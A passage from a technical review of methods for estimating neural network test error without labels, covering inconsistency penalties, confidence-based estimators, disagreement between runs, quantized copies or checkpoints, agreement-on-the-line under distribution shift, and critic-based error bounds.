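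Two of their findings matter for label-free estimates. Sharpness often predicted the gap much better when they measured it with larger weight changes rather than in the limit of very small ones. The formula ½ρ²λmax(F) assumes ρ is small, so LI's value of ρ may matter more than the formula implies. Their most reliable measure of complexity was the overall size of a network's class scores on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting the average score for each input. This measure requires no labels, and changing the weights doesn't affect it unless the scores change.

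### Training for consistency

A correlation can't show whether low inconsistency causes a small gap. Augmentation, for example, could reduce both. A more direct test is to reduce inconsistency during training and see whether the gap shrinks.

Johnson and Zhang did this with co-distillation, an existing method that trains two networks at the same time:

1. Start the two networks from different random weights.
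2. At each step, draw a separate batch of labeled examples for each network.
3. Update each network to reduce its usual loss plus the KL divergence between its outputs and the other network's outputs on that batch.
4. Repeat until training ends, then use either network.

The inconsistency penalty applies to training inputs, while Inc is measured on new ones, so the penalty was not guaranteed to lower Inc. In the ten cases, both the penalty and SAM generally reduced the gap. In several cases, networks trained with the penalty were sharper than those trained with SAM but had a much smaller gap, so lowering sharpness is not the only way to shrink the gap.

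The method also lowered test error. Adding the inconsistency penalty to SAM reduced an EfficientNet-B4's test error on Food101 from 6.00% to 5.77%. The penalty roughly doubles the computation because it requires two networks, but giving SAM alone twice as many updates did not improve the result. With 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and 41,000 unlabeled ones, penalizing inconsistency on the unlabeled images reduced the error of an existing method from 4.33% to 3.95%.

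Combining networks gave larger improvements. A single ResNet-18 on Food101 had a test error of 17.09% and an Inc of 0.30. Averaging the class scores of two networks reduced these to 14.99% and 0.14, and averaging two networks trained with the penalty reduced them to 14.07% and 0.10. These results are weaker evidence for a causal link, because averaging cancels some of the random differences between runs and can improve accuracy in other ways.

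A related experiment shows that the training procedure with lower Inc can have higher test error. Johnson and Zhang trained ResNet-18s on Food101 to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. With each teacher, encouraging consistency lowered both Inc and test error. But without that encouragement, networks with an EfficientNet teacher had lower test error than those with a ResNet-18 ensemble teacher (14.61% against 15.74%), despite slightly higher Inc (0.22 against 0.19).

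### Training for low LI

Kim and colleagues' Inconsistency-Aware Minimization (IAM) needs only one network. IAM-D adds a multiple of LI to the training loss. IAM-S works like SAM, except that it computes the gradient after applying the weight change that alters the outputs most, instead of the one that raises the loss most. Both usually find that change in a single step, so an update takes about as much compute as with SAM.

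The table compares their test errors, in percent, with those of ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SAM, and ASAM, a version of SAM based on adaptive sharpness. The ImageNet row is for a ResNet-50, and the other rows are for wide residual networks.

| Dataset | SGD | SAM | ASAM | IAM-D | IAM-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.68 | 3.31 | 3.15 | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.17 | 17.63 | 17.15 | 17.16 | 16.82 |
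| Fashion-MNIST | 4.45 | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.13 | 4.10 |
| SVHN | 3.82 | 3.47 | 3.24 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| ImageNet | 22.66 | 21.80 | not reported | 21.36 | 21.72 |

Both versions of IAM clearly beat SGD, even though SGD was allowed twice as many training epochs. Their advantage over the sharpness methods is smaller and less consistent. ASAM was best on CIFAR-10 and tied with IAM-D on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, IAM-S was slightly worse than SAM after 100 epochs and slightly better after 200. IAM-S beat SAM by more in some tests of other architectures, with an error of 30.09% against 32.24% for a vision transformer on ImageNet and 38.39% against 41.26% for an MLP-Mixer on CIFAR-100.

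For the four smaller datasets, Kim and colleagues averaged the lowest test error reached in each of three runs. Using the test labels to pick the best point in each run makes every figure look somewhat better than it would in practice, so differences of a few hundredths of a point mean little.

The evidence for a label-free penalty is strongest when most of the data are unlabeled. With 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, test error was 22.45% for SGD, 19.95% for SAM and 15.07% for IAM-D, which also used the unlabeled images. With 250 labels, all three did badly, and IAM-D's error of 61.77% was only about 2 points lower than the others.

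Kim and colleagues also added IAM-D to FixMatch, a method that trains a network on its own confident predictions for unlabeled images. This reduced test error from 6.26% to 5.30% on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, and from 32.84% to 28.95% on CIFAR-100 with 2,500 labels. Applying SAM to FixMatch's labeled examples instead raised the CIFAR-10 error to 9.90%. They argue that flatness on 250 images is a poor predictor of flatness on the rest of the data. Because SAM was applied only to the labeled images, this experiment is stronger evidence for using unlabeled inputs than for choosing LI over sharpness.

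### Why a good penalty can be a poor estimator

Cheng and colleagues distinguish between quantities that improve a model when training penalizes them and quantities that predict which of many models generalizes best. Weight decay, for example, penalizes the squared length of the weight vector and often improves test performance. But the squared length is unreliable for comparing networks, because rescaling the weights can change it without changing the function the network computes. In the two-weight model, the squared length is 2 for one version and about 100 for the other.

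Adding an LI penalty could improve every network a little even if LI still ranked the resulting networks badly. The penalty acts within one training setup, where the architecture, data and most other settings stay fixed, while an estimator has to compare models across setups.

Training can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the measure. Wen and colleagues expected SAM to fail whenever some of the flattest networks that fit the training data generalize badly. It did fail in their two-layer networks with constant offsets. But when they added a simplified normalization layer, SAM found networks that generalized well, even though there were equally flat ones that generalized badly. Sharpness couldn't distinguish the good solutions from the bad ones, so something else about the training process must have favored the good ones.

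The IAM results are ambiguous on this point. Increasing the number of search steps from one to five, which estimates LI more accurately during training, reduced the CIFAR-100 error from 17.16% to 16.62%. This suggests that LI itself matters. But with five steps, splitting each batch into groups of 16 images and finding a separate weight change for each group reduced the error further, to 15.26%. This larger improvement came from departing from LI's definition, which requires one weight change for all inputs.

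Finally, a network can lower its LI without generalizing any better. Suppose a two-class classifier has a single weight w and its class scores differ by wx. At x = 1, doubling w from 2 to 4 raises the probability of the favored class from 88% to 98% and, for a fixed small ρ, cuts LI to about a sixth. No predicted class changes, but if the favored class is wrong, the cross-entropy rises from 2.1 to 4.0. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed a similar problem with adaptive sharpness, which keeps falling as a linear model's weights grow after the model has fitted its training data. In their supervised image experiments, Kim and colleagues trained every method with label smoothing, which discourages such overconfidence, so those experiments don't show whether the LI penalty would work as well without label smoothing.

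## Does disagreement add anything to the model's own confidence?

Disagreement usually adds little to a model's own confidence, unless that confidence is inflated and there are no labels to correct it. Average confidence already estimates accuracy using one network and one pass over unlabeled inputs. For picking out individual wrong predictions, comparing rounded copies of a language model barely improved on confidence, and making small changes to ordinary images did worse. Comparing checkpoints from a single training run gave a clearer gain.

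### Average confidence

A network's confidence in a prediction is its highest softmax probability. If the network's confidence is calibrated, meaning that its expected calibration error is zero, its average confidence equals its accuracy. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves a version of this for safety classifiers, showing that the average of a calibrated score is an unbiased estimate of the classifier's accuracy. This is no longer guaranteed if the input distribution changes after calibration.

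*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that raw softmax probabilities tend to be too high, and a second model can help reveal this. Suppose a network sorts 1,000 images into two classes. On 800 easy images, every training run is right with 99% confidence. On each of the other 200, 70% of runs predict one class and 30% the other, always with 95% confidence, and the majority prediction is right on 140 of them. A single run gets 84 images wrong on average, an error rate of 8.4%, but its average confidence of 98.2% implies an error rate of 1.8%. Two runs disagree on average on 42% of the hard images, or 8.4% of the total, which matches the true error rate.

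Disagreement works here because the votes are calibrated even though the softmax probabilities aren't. If all the runs predicted the same class on every hard image, disagreement would be zero, and even the overconfident estimate of 1.8% would be closer to the true error.

Recalibrating the network with labeled data would also fix the problem. Lowering its confidence to 58% on the hard images and raising it to 100% on the easy ones would bring the confidence-based estimate to 8.4%. But labels from the same distribution would already give the error rate, so recalibration helps mainly when the new data come from a different distribution, and then the correction may no longer fit.

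### Thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, uses labels from the original distribution to estimate the error on new data:

1. Measure the network's error rate on labeled validation data.
2. Find the threshold t for which the share of validation examples with confidence below t equals that error rate.
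3. On the new, unlabeled data, report the share of examples with confidence below t as the predicted error rate.

For example, if the validation error is 8% and 8% of validation examples have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 15% of the new examples fall below 0.7, the predicted error is 15%. The examples below the threshold don't have to be the ones the network gets wrong, as long as there are as many of them as there are errors. Uniform overconfidence doesn't change the prediction, because it raises the threshold along with the confidences.

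The new data could need a different threshold. Garg and colleagues found that the original threshold worked very well on the shifts they tried, but it may not work as well on others.

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) replaced confidence in this method with a consistency score, which is high when small changes to an image barely change the prediction. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy estimate was off by an average of 4.9 percentage points with confidence and 12.4 with consistency. Using average confidence itself as the estimate gave an error of 9.1 points.

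### Spread over classes

A network can be confident and still assign nearly all inputs to a few classes. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, observed that this often happens when the data change, because the network's internal features bunch into a few clusters. They found that, across 95 corrupted versions of the validation images, each of four ImageNet models had a rank correlation above 0.95 between its accuracy and how evenly it spread its predictions over classes.

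They combined confidence and spread using the nuclear norm. The softmax probabilities form a matrix with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of C classes. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and dividing it by √(min(n, C) × n) gives a score of at most 1. With two classes, a network scores 1 if it puts half the inputs in each class with full confidence, 0.71 if it puts every input in the same class with full confidence, and 0.5 if it always outputs 50–50.

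*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well twelve such measures track one model's accuracy across many datasets and rank many models on one dataset. The table gives averages for four of the measures over all the paper's settings.

| Measure | R², one model on many datasets | Rank correlation, many models on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.863 | 0.656 |
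| Thresholded confidence | 0.891 | 0.760 |
| Evenness of predicted classes | 0.914 | 0.529 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.984 | 0.883 |

The nuclear norm did best overall, but average thresholded confidence (ATC) was slightly better at ranking ImageNet models (0.942 against 0.935). ATC was much worse on WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts (0.551 against 0.856). The R² column also favors the nuclear norm in one respect, because it doesn't account for the extra data that method needs. An evaluator must have datasets with known accuracy to fit the line that turns a nuclear norm score into an accuracy, whereas ATC gives an error rate directly.

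Measures of spread assume that the classes are about equally common. In a set of wildlife photographs that mostly show one species, an accurate classifier should predict that species most of the time, but a measure of evenness gives it a lower score for doing so. On iWildCam, one such dataset, evenness had a rank correlation of −0.415 with performance. The nuclear norm still had a correlation of 0.876 there, but in a separate test on ImageNet it became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one.

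Average confidence still tracked accuracy at every level of imbalance in that test. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* argues that confidence-based estimates work poorly on imbalanced medical images because networks' confidence is biased against rare classes. It corrects this bias separately for each class. The two findings are compatible because a biased estimate can still rise and fall with accuracy.

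None of the twelve measures compares separate models, so the benchmark can't show whether a second training run would improve on the nuclear norm. It does set a high standard for a second run, because the nuclear norm needs only one network's outputs.

### From error rates to individual errors

Estimating a model's error rate on a dataset and finding its wrong predictions are separate problems. If a classifier is 92% accurate and assigns 92% confidence to every prediction, its confidence is a perfect estimate of its accuracy but does not show which predictions to check.

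Disagreement between two runs has a similar limit. With two classes and equal error rates, each network is wrong in half of their disagreements. If the disagreement rate also equals the error rate, flagging every disagreement catches only half of the first network's errors, and half of the flags are false alarms. In the example with 1,000 images, this flags 42 of the first network's 84 errors and 42 of its correct predictions.

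Graded scores can do better. Researchers usually judge them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A random ranking gets an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, so correcting overconfidence with a rule that preserves this order doesn't change it.

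### Perturbing the weights by rounding

Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested whether a lower-precision copy of a language model can reveal the original's mistakes. They stored the weights of two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, at 8 bits each and had them answer 8,398 multiple-choice questions. They then ran a second copy of each model, with weights rounded to between 3 and 6 bits, on the same questions.

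The best disagreement score, chosen on half the questions and tested on the rest, was 1 minus the probability that the 6-bit copy assigned to the 8-bit copy's answer. The main baseline was the entropy of the 8-bit copy's own probabilities, which is high when they are spread over several options and can be computed without running a second copy.

| Score | Extra cost, in 8-bit passes | AUROC, 0.6B model | AUROC, 1.7B model |
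|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0 | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Disagreement with the 6-bit copy | 0.76 | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Confidence measures plus disagreement | 0.76 | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| Same model, options reordered | 1.00 | 0.732 | 0.809 |

By itself, disagreement was no better than entropy. Adding it to the confidence measures gave a tiny gain of 0.009 on the smaller model. The gain is real, because it disappeared when Khan and T shuffled the disagreement scores among questions from the same benchmark with similar entropy. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.83 with entropy, so it mostly repeated what the first copy's probabilities already showed.

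Rounding too far made the signal misleading. The 3-bit copy of the smaller model was close to guessing, so it disagreed most with confident answers, which were more often right. One measure of its disagreement had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance. Rounding to 4 bits also did no better than random noise with the same average squared size. The noise had an average AUROC of 0.597 over three draws, ranging from 0.531 to 0.649, against 0.550 for rounding.

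Moving the answer options by one position and asking again worked much better, although this changes the input instead of the weights. Language models' answers are known to depend on the order of the options. If a wrong answer has a high probability because of its position, that probability will likely fall when the options move. Entropy can't show whether a high probability comes from the answer's position.

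Even that gain may not justify the extra computation. When the smaller model could pass difficult questions to the larger one, using reordered options to choose 20% of the questions to pass gave an overall accuracy of 56.7%. With the same total computation, using entropy to choose allowed 51% of the questions to be passed and gave an accuracy of 61.3%. These results cover only two small models and simulated rounding, and larger models usually lose less accuracy from rounding.

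### Perturbing the inputs

Kalita and Singh computed a consistency score by altering each image in six mild ways, including a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and a little noise. The score combines how often the predicted class stays the same with how little the confidence changes. Across 16 combinations of dataset and convolutional network, the score's average AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the model's original confidence, and the score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. It also did worse on average in every other family of models they tried.

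A short argument explains why:

1. Let γ be the gap between the highest class score and the next highest, and let Δ be the list of changes in the class scores when the image is altered.
2. The predicted class can change only if another class catches up, so the fall in the top score plus the rise in the other must be at least γ.
3. The sum of two such changes is at most √2 times the length of Δ. A change of class therefore requires γ ≤ √2‖Δ‖.

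If the gap is 3 and Δ has length 2, for instance, the prediction can't change, because √2 × 2 is about 2.8.

The original output already contains the gap γ, so consistency can add information only if the class scores change more for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same original scores. Kalita and Singh checked this by grouping images with similar gaps. Within these groups, the size of the change separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. The inequality holds regardless of what changes the scores, so the same check would be informative for rounded or retrained networks.

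The exceptions came where something had distorted the original confidence. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy pixel noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than that of the gap γ. Blurring was the most useful change, probably because it removes some of the noise, exposing predictions that depended on it. But a detector that combined confidence with consistency gained 0.13 when Kalita and Singh fitted it on labeled images with the same corruption, and only 0.009 when they fitted it on clean images.

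Consistency also helped detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a confident mistake. For the weakest attack, it distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but in one test doing so cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 6%.

### Perturbing the training time

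Training produces a series of intermediate models, and developers often save some of them as checkpoints. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, proposed using these to decide which predictions to reject. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives the score for an input as

g = Σ (t/T)^k a_t

where a_t is 1 if checkpoint t predicts a different class from the final model and 0 otherwise, T is the number of checkpoints, and k controls how much more late disagreements count. Inputs with a high g are rejected. The idea is that a network settles early on easy inputs but keeps changing its prediction on hard ones. Values of k from 1 to 3 worked best.

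Rabanser tested the score with ResNet-18s on four image datasets. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, on the predictions left after rejecting the most uncertain 10% or 30%.

| Dataset | Confidence, reject 10% | Checkpoints, reject 10% | Ensemble, reject 10% | Confidence, reject 30% | Checkpoints, reject 30% | Ensemble, reject 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4 | 96.5 | 96.8 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
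| CIFAR-100 | 78.2 | 80.4 | 80.2 | 86.4 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| Food101 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 86.2 | 92.1 | 93.7 | 94.5 |
| StanfordCars | 83.0 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 90.8 | 93.6 | 92.4 |

Checkpoint disagreement found errors better than the final network's confidence in every comparison. The gain was 0.1 to 2.2 points after rejecting 10% of the inputs and 0.6 to 2.8 points after rejecting 30%. It appears to be real, since the standard deviations over five runs were at most 0.2 points. Disagreement must therefore contain information that confidence lacks, although these results don't show how well the two would work together.

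The ensemble's score is the confidence of the averaged probabilities from ten separately trained networks, not how much the networks disagree. Averaging can help even where disagreement doesn't. When Kalita and Singh averaged CIFAR-10 networks' predictions over flipped and shifted copies of each image, AUROC rose from 0.920 to 0.939, while their consistency score reached only 0.904.

Checkpoints matched the ensemble on some datasets with much less training compute, because they come from a single run and only need to be stored. Each prediction still takes one pass per checkpoint. Ten checkpoints were enough when the model rejected up to 30% to 50% of inputs, but 25 to 50 worked better over the full range of rejection rates. The method can't be used on a finished model if its developer kept no checkpoints. Rabanser also warns that very large networks or aggressive learning-rate schedules can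 make the late checkpoints almost identical, which weakens the signal.

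## Do the estimates hold on different data and for pretrained models?

The disagreement rate is an unreliable estimate of test error once the data change, because networks trained the same way can make the same new mistakes. Comparing agreement on the old and new data across several networks works much better. On eight data shifts where agreement followed a clear pattern, its accuracy estimates were off by less than 4 percentage points on average. This method also works for fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model if each copy starts with a different random final layer. Finished language models share so many errors, even when they come from different developers, that their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

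### Mistakes that every run shares

Suppose two networks each have a test error of 8% on the original data and disagree on 8% of the images. In a new dataset, 80% of the images resemble the old ones, and the other 20% have an unfamiliar background that leads both networks to the same wrong class. Test error rises to 26.4% (0.8 × 8% + 20%), but disagreement falls to 6.4% (0.8 × 8%), so someone who looked only at disagreement would wrongly conclude that the networks had improved.

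The theorem behind the Generalization Disagreement Equality (GDE) covers distribution shift only if the vote shares stay calibrated on the new data. Kirsch and Gal found that calibration was worse on CINIC-10 than on CIFAR-10.

Jiang and colleagues tested the equality on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches that share the same seven classes. They trained pairs of ResNet50s on one of the four domains, then measured test error and disagreement on all four. Some pairs started from random weights and others from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

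Disagreement was close to test error for many combinations of training and test domain. For the pretrained networks, it failed to match test error in only three of the twelve combinations where the two domains differed: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. Disagreement often matched test error better for the pretrained networks than for the randomly initialized ones. This surprised Jiang and colleagues, who had expected pretraining to push both networks in a pair toward the same features, so that they would rarely disagree.

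All three failures involve photographs and drawings, but the shift from cartoons to photographs was not one of them. We therefore can't predict where the equality will fail from how different two domains look alone. Without labels, an evaluator could not have told the three bad estimates from the nine good ones.

### Agreement-on-the-line

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) use how agreement changes between the old data and the new to predict how accuracy will change, without assuming that disagreement equals error on the new data.

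Their method builds on a finding by Miller and colleagues. For many shifts, if you plot many models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data, the points lie close to a straight line. The fit is closest after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the value below which that proportion of a standard normal distribution lies. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

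Finding that line requires labels for the new data, but Baek and colleagues discovered that agreement between pairs of networks, which needs no labels, often lies on nearly the same line. They used at least 150 networks for most shifts and 50 for ImageNetV2. The table compares the two lines for three sets of images collected to imitate the originals (CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNetV2), satellite images (fMoW), tissue images (Camelyon17) and wildlife photographs (iWildCam).

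| Shift | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Intercept, accuracy | Intercept, agreement | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | −0.216 | −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 | 0.993 |
| fMoW | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.226 |
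| iWildCam | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 | 0.424 |

The GDE doesn't explain this match, because it applies to runs of one training procedure. These pairs include networks with different architectures, and the networks' agreement doesn't equal their accuracy. Baek and colleagues left the explanation to future work.

The simpler of their two algorithms, ALine-S, needs labeled data from the old distribution, unlabeled data from the new one, and a set of models:

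1. Measure each model's accuracy on the old data.
2. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the old data and on the new data.
3. Apply the probit transform to these agreement rates and fit a line that predicts new agreement from old agreement.
4. Apply the probit transform to each model's old accuracy, use the line to predict its new value, and convert the result back to a percentage.

Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 84.1% of the old images and 74.3% of the new ones, while another pair agrees on 97.7% and 93.4%. After the transform, the line through these two points has a slope of about 0.86 and an intercept of about −0.20, much like the agreement line for CIFAR-10.1. If a network is 95% accurate on the old images, the transform turns its accuracy into 1.645. With the exact CIFAR-10.1 values, its predicted transformed accuracy on the new images is 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 ≈ 1.205,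 which corresponds to 88.6%. The accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 87.9%.

ALine-D also uses the agreement of the particular models in question. If P stands for the probit transform and a for the slope, each pair of models gives one equation:

average P(new accuracy) = P(new agreement) + a × [average P(old accuracy) − P(old agreement)]

The averages are over the two models in the pair. Suppose both are 95% accurate on the old data and agree on 94% of it. The line predicts they will agree on 87.0% of the new data, but they agree on only 86%. ALine-S doesn't use this difference and still predicts 88.6% accuracy for each. The equation gives 1.080 + 0.857 × (1.645 − 1.555) ≈ 1.157, which lowers their estimated accuracy to about 87.6%. With three or more models, there are enough equations to estimate each model's accuracy separately, and ALine-D finds the values that best fit all the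 equations.

### Accuracy of the estimates and a partial check

The next table gives the average error of each method's accuracy estimates, in percentage points. Raw agreement uses the agreement rate itself as the estimate.

| Shift | ALine-D | ALine-S | Thresholded confidence | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
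| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.31 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered saturation | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 4.14 |
| fMoW | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

ALine-D beat raw agreement on all ten shifts. Its lead over average thresholded confidence (ATC) was small on most of the first eight, and ATC was better on ImageNetV2. But ATC tended to be inaccurate for the weaker networks, while ALine-D was about as accurate for weak networks as for strong ones.

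Both ALine methods did worse on Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Unlike ATC, they have a warning sign that would have let an evaluator anticipate this without labels. If agreement on the old and new data doesn't form a clear line, accuracy probably doesn't either. The R² of the agreement line was only 0.23 and 0.42 on these two datasets, compared with at least 0.97 on the other shifts for which Baek and colleagues list it.

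An estimate can pass this check and still be poor, because agreement can form a line that differs from the accuracy line. On CIFAR-10.2 the agreement line had an R² of 0.996, but its slope differed significantly from that of the accuracy line, and ALine-D's error was the largest of the first eight. For several kinds of classifier other than neural networks, agreement also formed a line on some shifts, but not the same line as accuracy. In the example with unfamiliar backgrounds, agreement rises from 92% to 93.6% while accuracy falls from 92% to 73.6%. If every pair of networks behaved this way, the method would predict no loss of accuracy. It works only if agreement between networks falls on new data by about as much as their accuracy does.

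The method can use checkpoints from a single training run instead of a large collection of separately trained models. With these checkpoints, Baek and colleagues got an average error of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2, somewhat worse than with independent networks.

### Copies of one pretrained model

Many developers now briefly fine-tune a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, for their own task. Copies fine-tuned from the same model start with the same weights, which change only slightly, so the copies may still make the same mistakes as each other on unfamiliar data.

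*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways to make the copies differ. Each copy gets its own random final layer (the "head"), its own order of training examples, or its own random 10% of the examples. For images, the researchers froze CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and captions, and trained only the head. For text, they fine-tuned all the weights of two small language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M.

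The table shows ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, so predicting 72% when the true score is 80% counts as a 10% error. The tasks were classifying corrupted CIFAR-10 images, answering questions about Amazon reviews and Reddit comments after training on a standard question-answering dataset, and judging how pairs of sentences relate (SNLI).

| What differs between copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Amazon | Reddit | SNLI |
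|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random head | 14.64 | 6.34 | 3.48 | 11.70 |
| Data order | 37.01 | 10.30 | 9.59 | 15.40 |
| Data subset | 35.85 | 16.21 | 13.94 | 15.50 |

Random heads worked best on every task, and the difference was largest for images. With the other two sources of randomness, the copies agreed almost as often on the new data as on the old, so the agreement line predicted too small a drop in accuracy. For the CLIP models, agreement still formed a strong line, so the usual check would not have revealed the problem.

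For networks trained from scratch, by contrast, the choice of randomness has little effect on agreement-on-the-line. The 2024 paper offers no theory for why the head matters so much after pretraining. Brief training may barely change the head in directions along which the training features hardly vary. The head would then keep most of its random starting values in those directions, and different starting values could lead to different predictions on new inputs that do vary along them.

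Another way to get diverse models is to fine-tune several foundation models, which worked well for text. Models based on GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and others lay on the same accuracy line despite their different pretraining data, and their agreement followed it closely. With both random heads and several base models, ALine-D's error on the Reddit questions was 3.6%, compared with 19.1% for ATC and 26.6% for raw agreement. The comparison is not quite fair to ATC, because ATC was predicting exact matches while ALine-D was predicting a score that gives partial credit. For images, foundation models with different pretraining data can lie on different accuracy lines, so the researchers used only CLIP. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ALine-D's error was 5.4% and ATC's was 6.9%, after the researchers excluded corruptions with an R² of 0.95 or less. On ImageNetV2, ATC was clearly better, with an error of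 3.0% compared with 8.4% for ALine-D.

The method was not reliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning. The study covered models with up to seven billion weights and did not include long written answers.

### Training a critic to disagree

Rather than hoping that two models will disagree where one is wrong, an evaluator can train the second model to disagree as much as possible. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use this idea to get an upper bound on test error. For any classifier h, let Δ(h) be the share of new inputs on which h disagrees with the model under evaluation, minus the share of old inputs on which it does. If h always gives the right answer, its disagreement with the model is the model's test error, so

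new error = old error + Δ(truth)

The evaluator doesn't know Δ(truth), but can train a classifier called a critic to agree with the model on the old data and disagree with it on the new data. If the critic's Δ is at least as large as Δ(truth), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

new error ≤ old error + Δ(critic) + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ)/(2nm))

where n is the number of labeled old examples and m the number of unlabeled new ones. The old error and Δ(critic) are measured on these samples. Suppose the model's old error is 8%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the old inputs and 20% of the new ones. The first two terms add up to 26%. With 5,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.01, the last term adds 4.8 points, so the bound is 30.8%.

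The critic could catch mistakes that every run shares. If the model's internal features distinguish images with the unfamiliar background from the rest, the critic can learn to disagree on exactly those images, even though two ordinary runs would agree on them.

The result depends on how flexible the critic is. A critic that could compute anything might agree with the model on all the old data and disagree on all the new data, which would make the bound useless. If the critic is too simple, it might disagree with the model less than the true labels do, and the bound would be too low. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics whose only input is the model's internal features or its class scores. They argue that the true labels are not chosen to make the model look bad, so some simple critic should usually make it look worse than they do. But they note that, apart from sampling error, this assumption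 is equivalent to the bound itself, so an evaluator can't confirm it without labels for the new data.

The assumption at least suggests that the bound will fail for models trained with domain-adversarial training. This method adjusts a model's features so that old and new inputs look alike, which makes it hard for a critic to treat the two sets differently, whether or not the model is right about the new inputs. The table covers eleven image datasets and lists models trained this way separately. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than the estimate, and the average error is in percentage points.

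| Method | Average error, other models | Coverage, other models | Average error, domain-adversarial | Coverage, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 | 18% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Critic on class scores | 15.0 | 99% | 9.4 | 75% |
| Critic on class scores, no sampling margin | 8.3 | 76% | 6.4 | 42% |

For ordinary models, ATC's estimates were closer to the true error on average, but they were too low in 70% of cases. The bound based on class scores almost never underestimated the error, but it overstated it by about 15 points. The better choice depends on how harmful it would be to deploy a model that performs worse than expected.

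Two later papers change how the critic learns. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, point out that old and new data often overlap, so the critic has to agree with the model on some inputs and disagree on similar ones. They train another classifier to tell the two datasets apart, and give new inputs less weight if they look like old ones. For models without domain-adversarial training, this reduced the average error of the class-score bound from 15.3 to 11.9 points in their replication. But coverage fell from 99% to 93%, although they had set δ to allow a failure rate of only 1%, so part of the improvement comes from making the bound less reliable.

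In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in the loss used to train the original critic. Counting disagreements gives no gradient to follow, so Rosenfeld and Garg used a smooth substitute that compares the critic's score for the model's chosen class with its average score for the other classes. With three or more classes, a critic that agrees with the model can have a lower loss than one that disagrees. Suppose the model picks class 1. A critic with scores of 2, 3 and −3 picks class 2, so it disagrees, and its loss is 2.13. A critic with scores of 2, 1.9 and 1.9 agrees with the model but has a loss of only 0.74.

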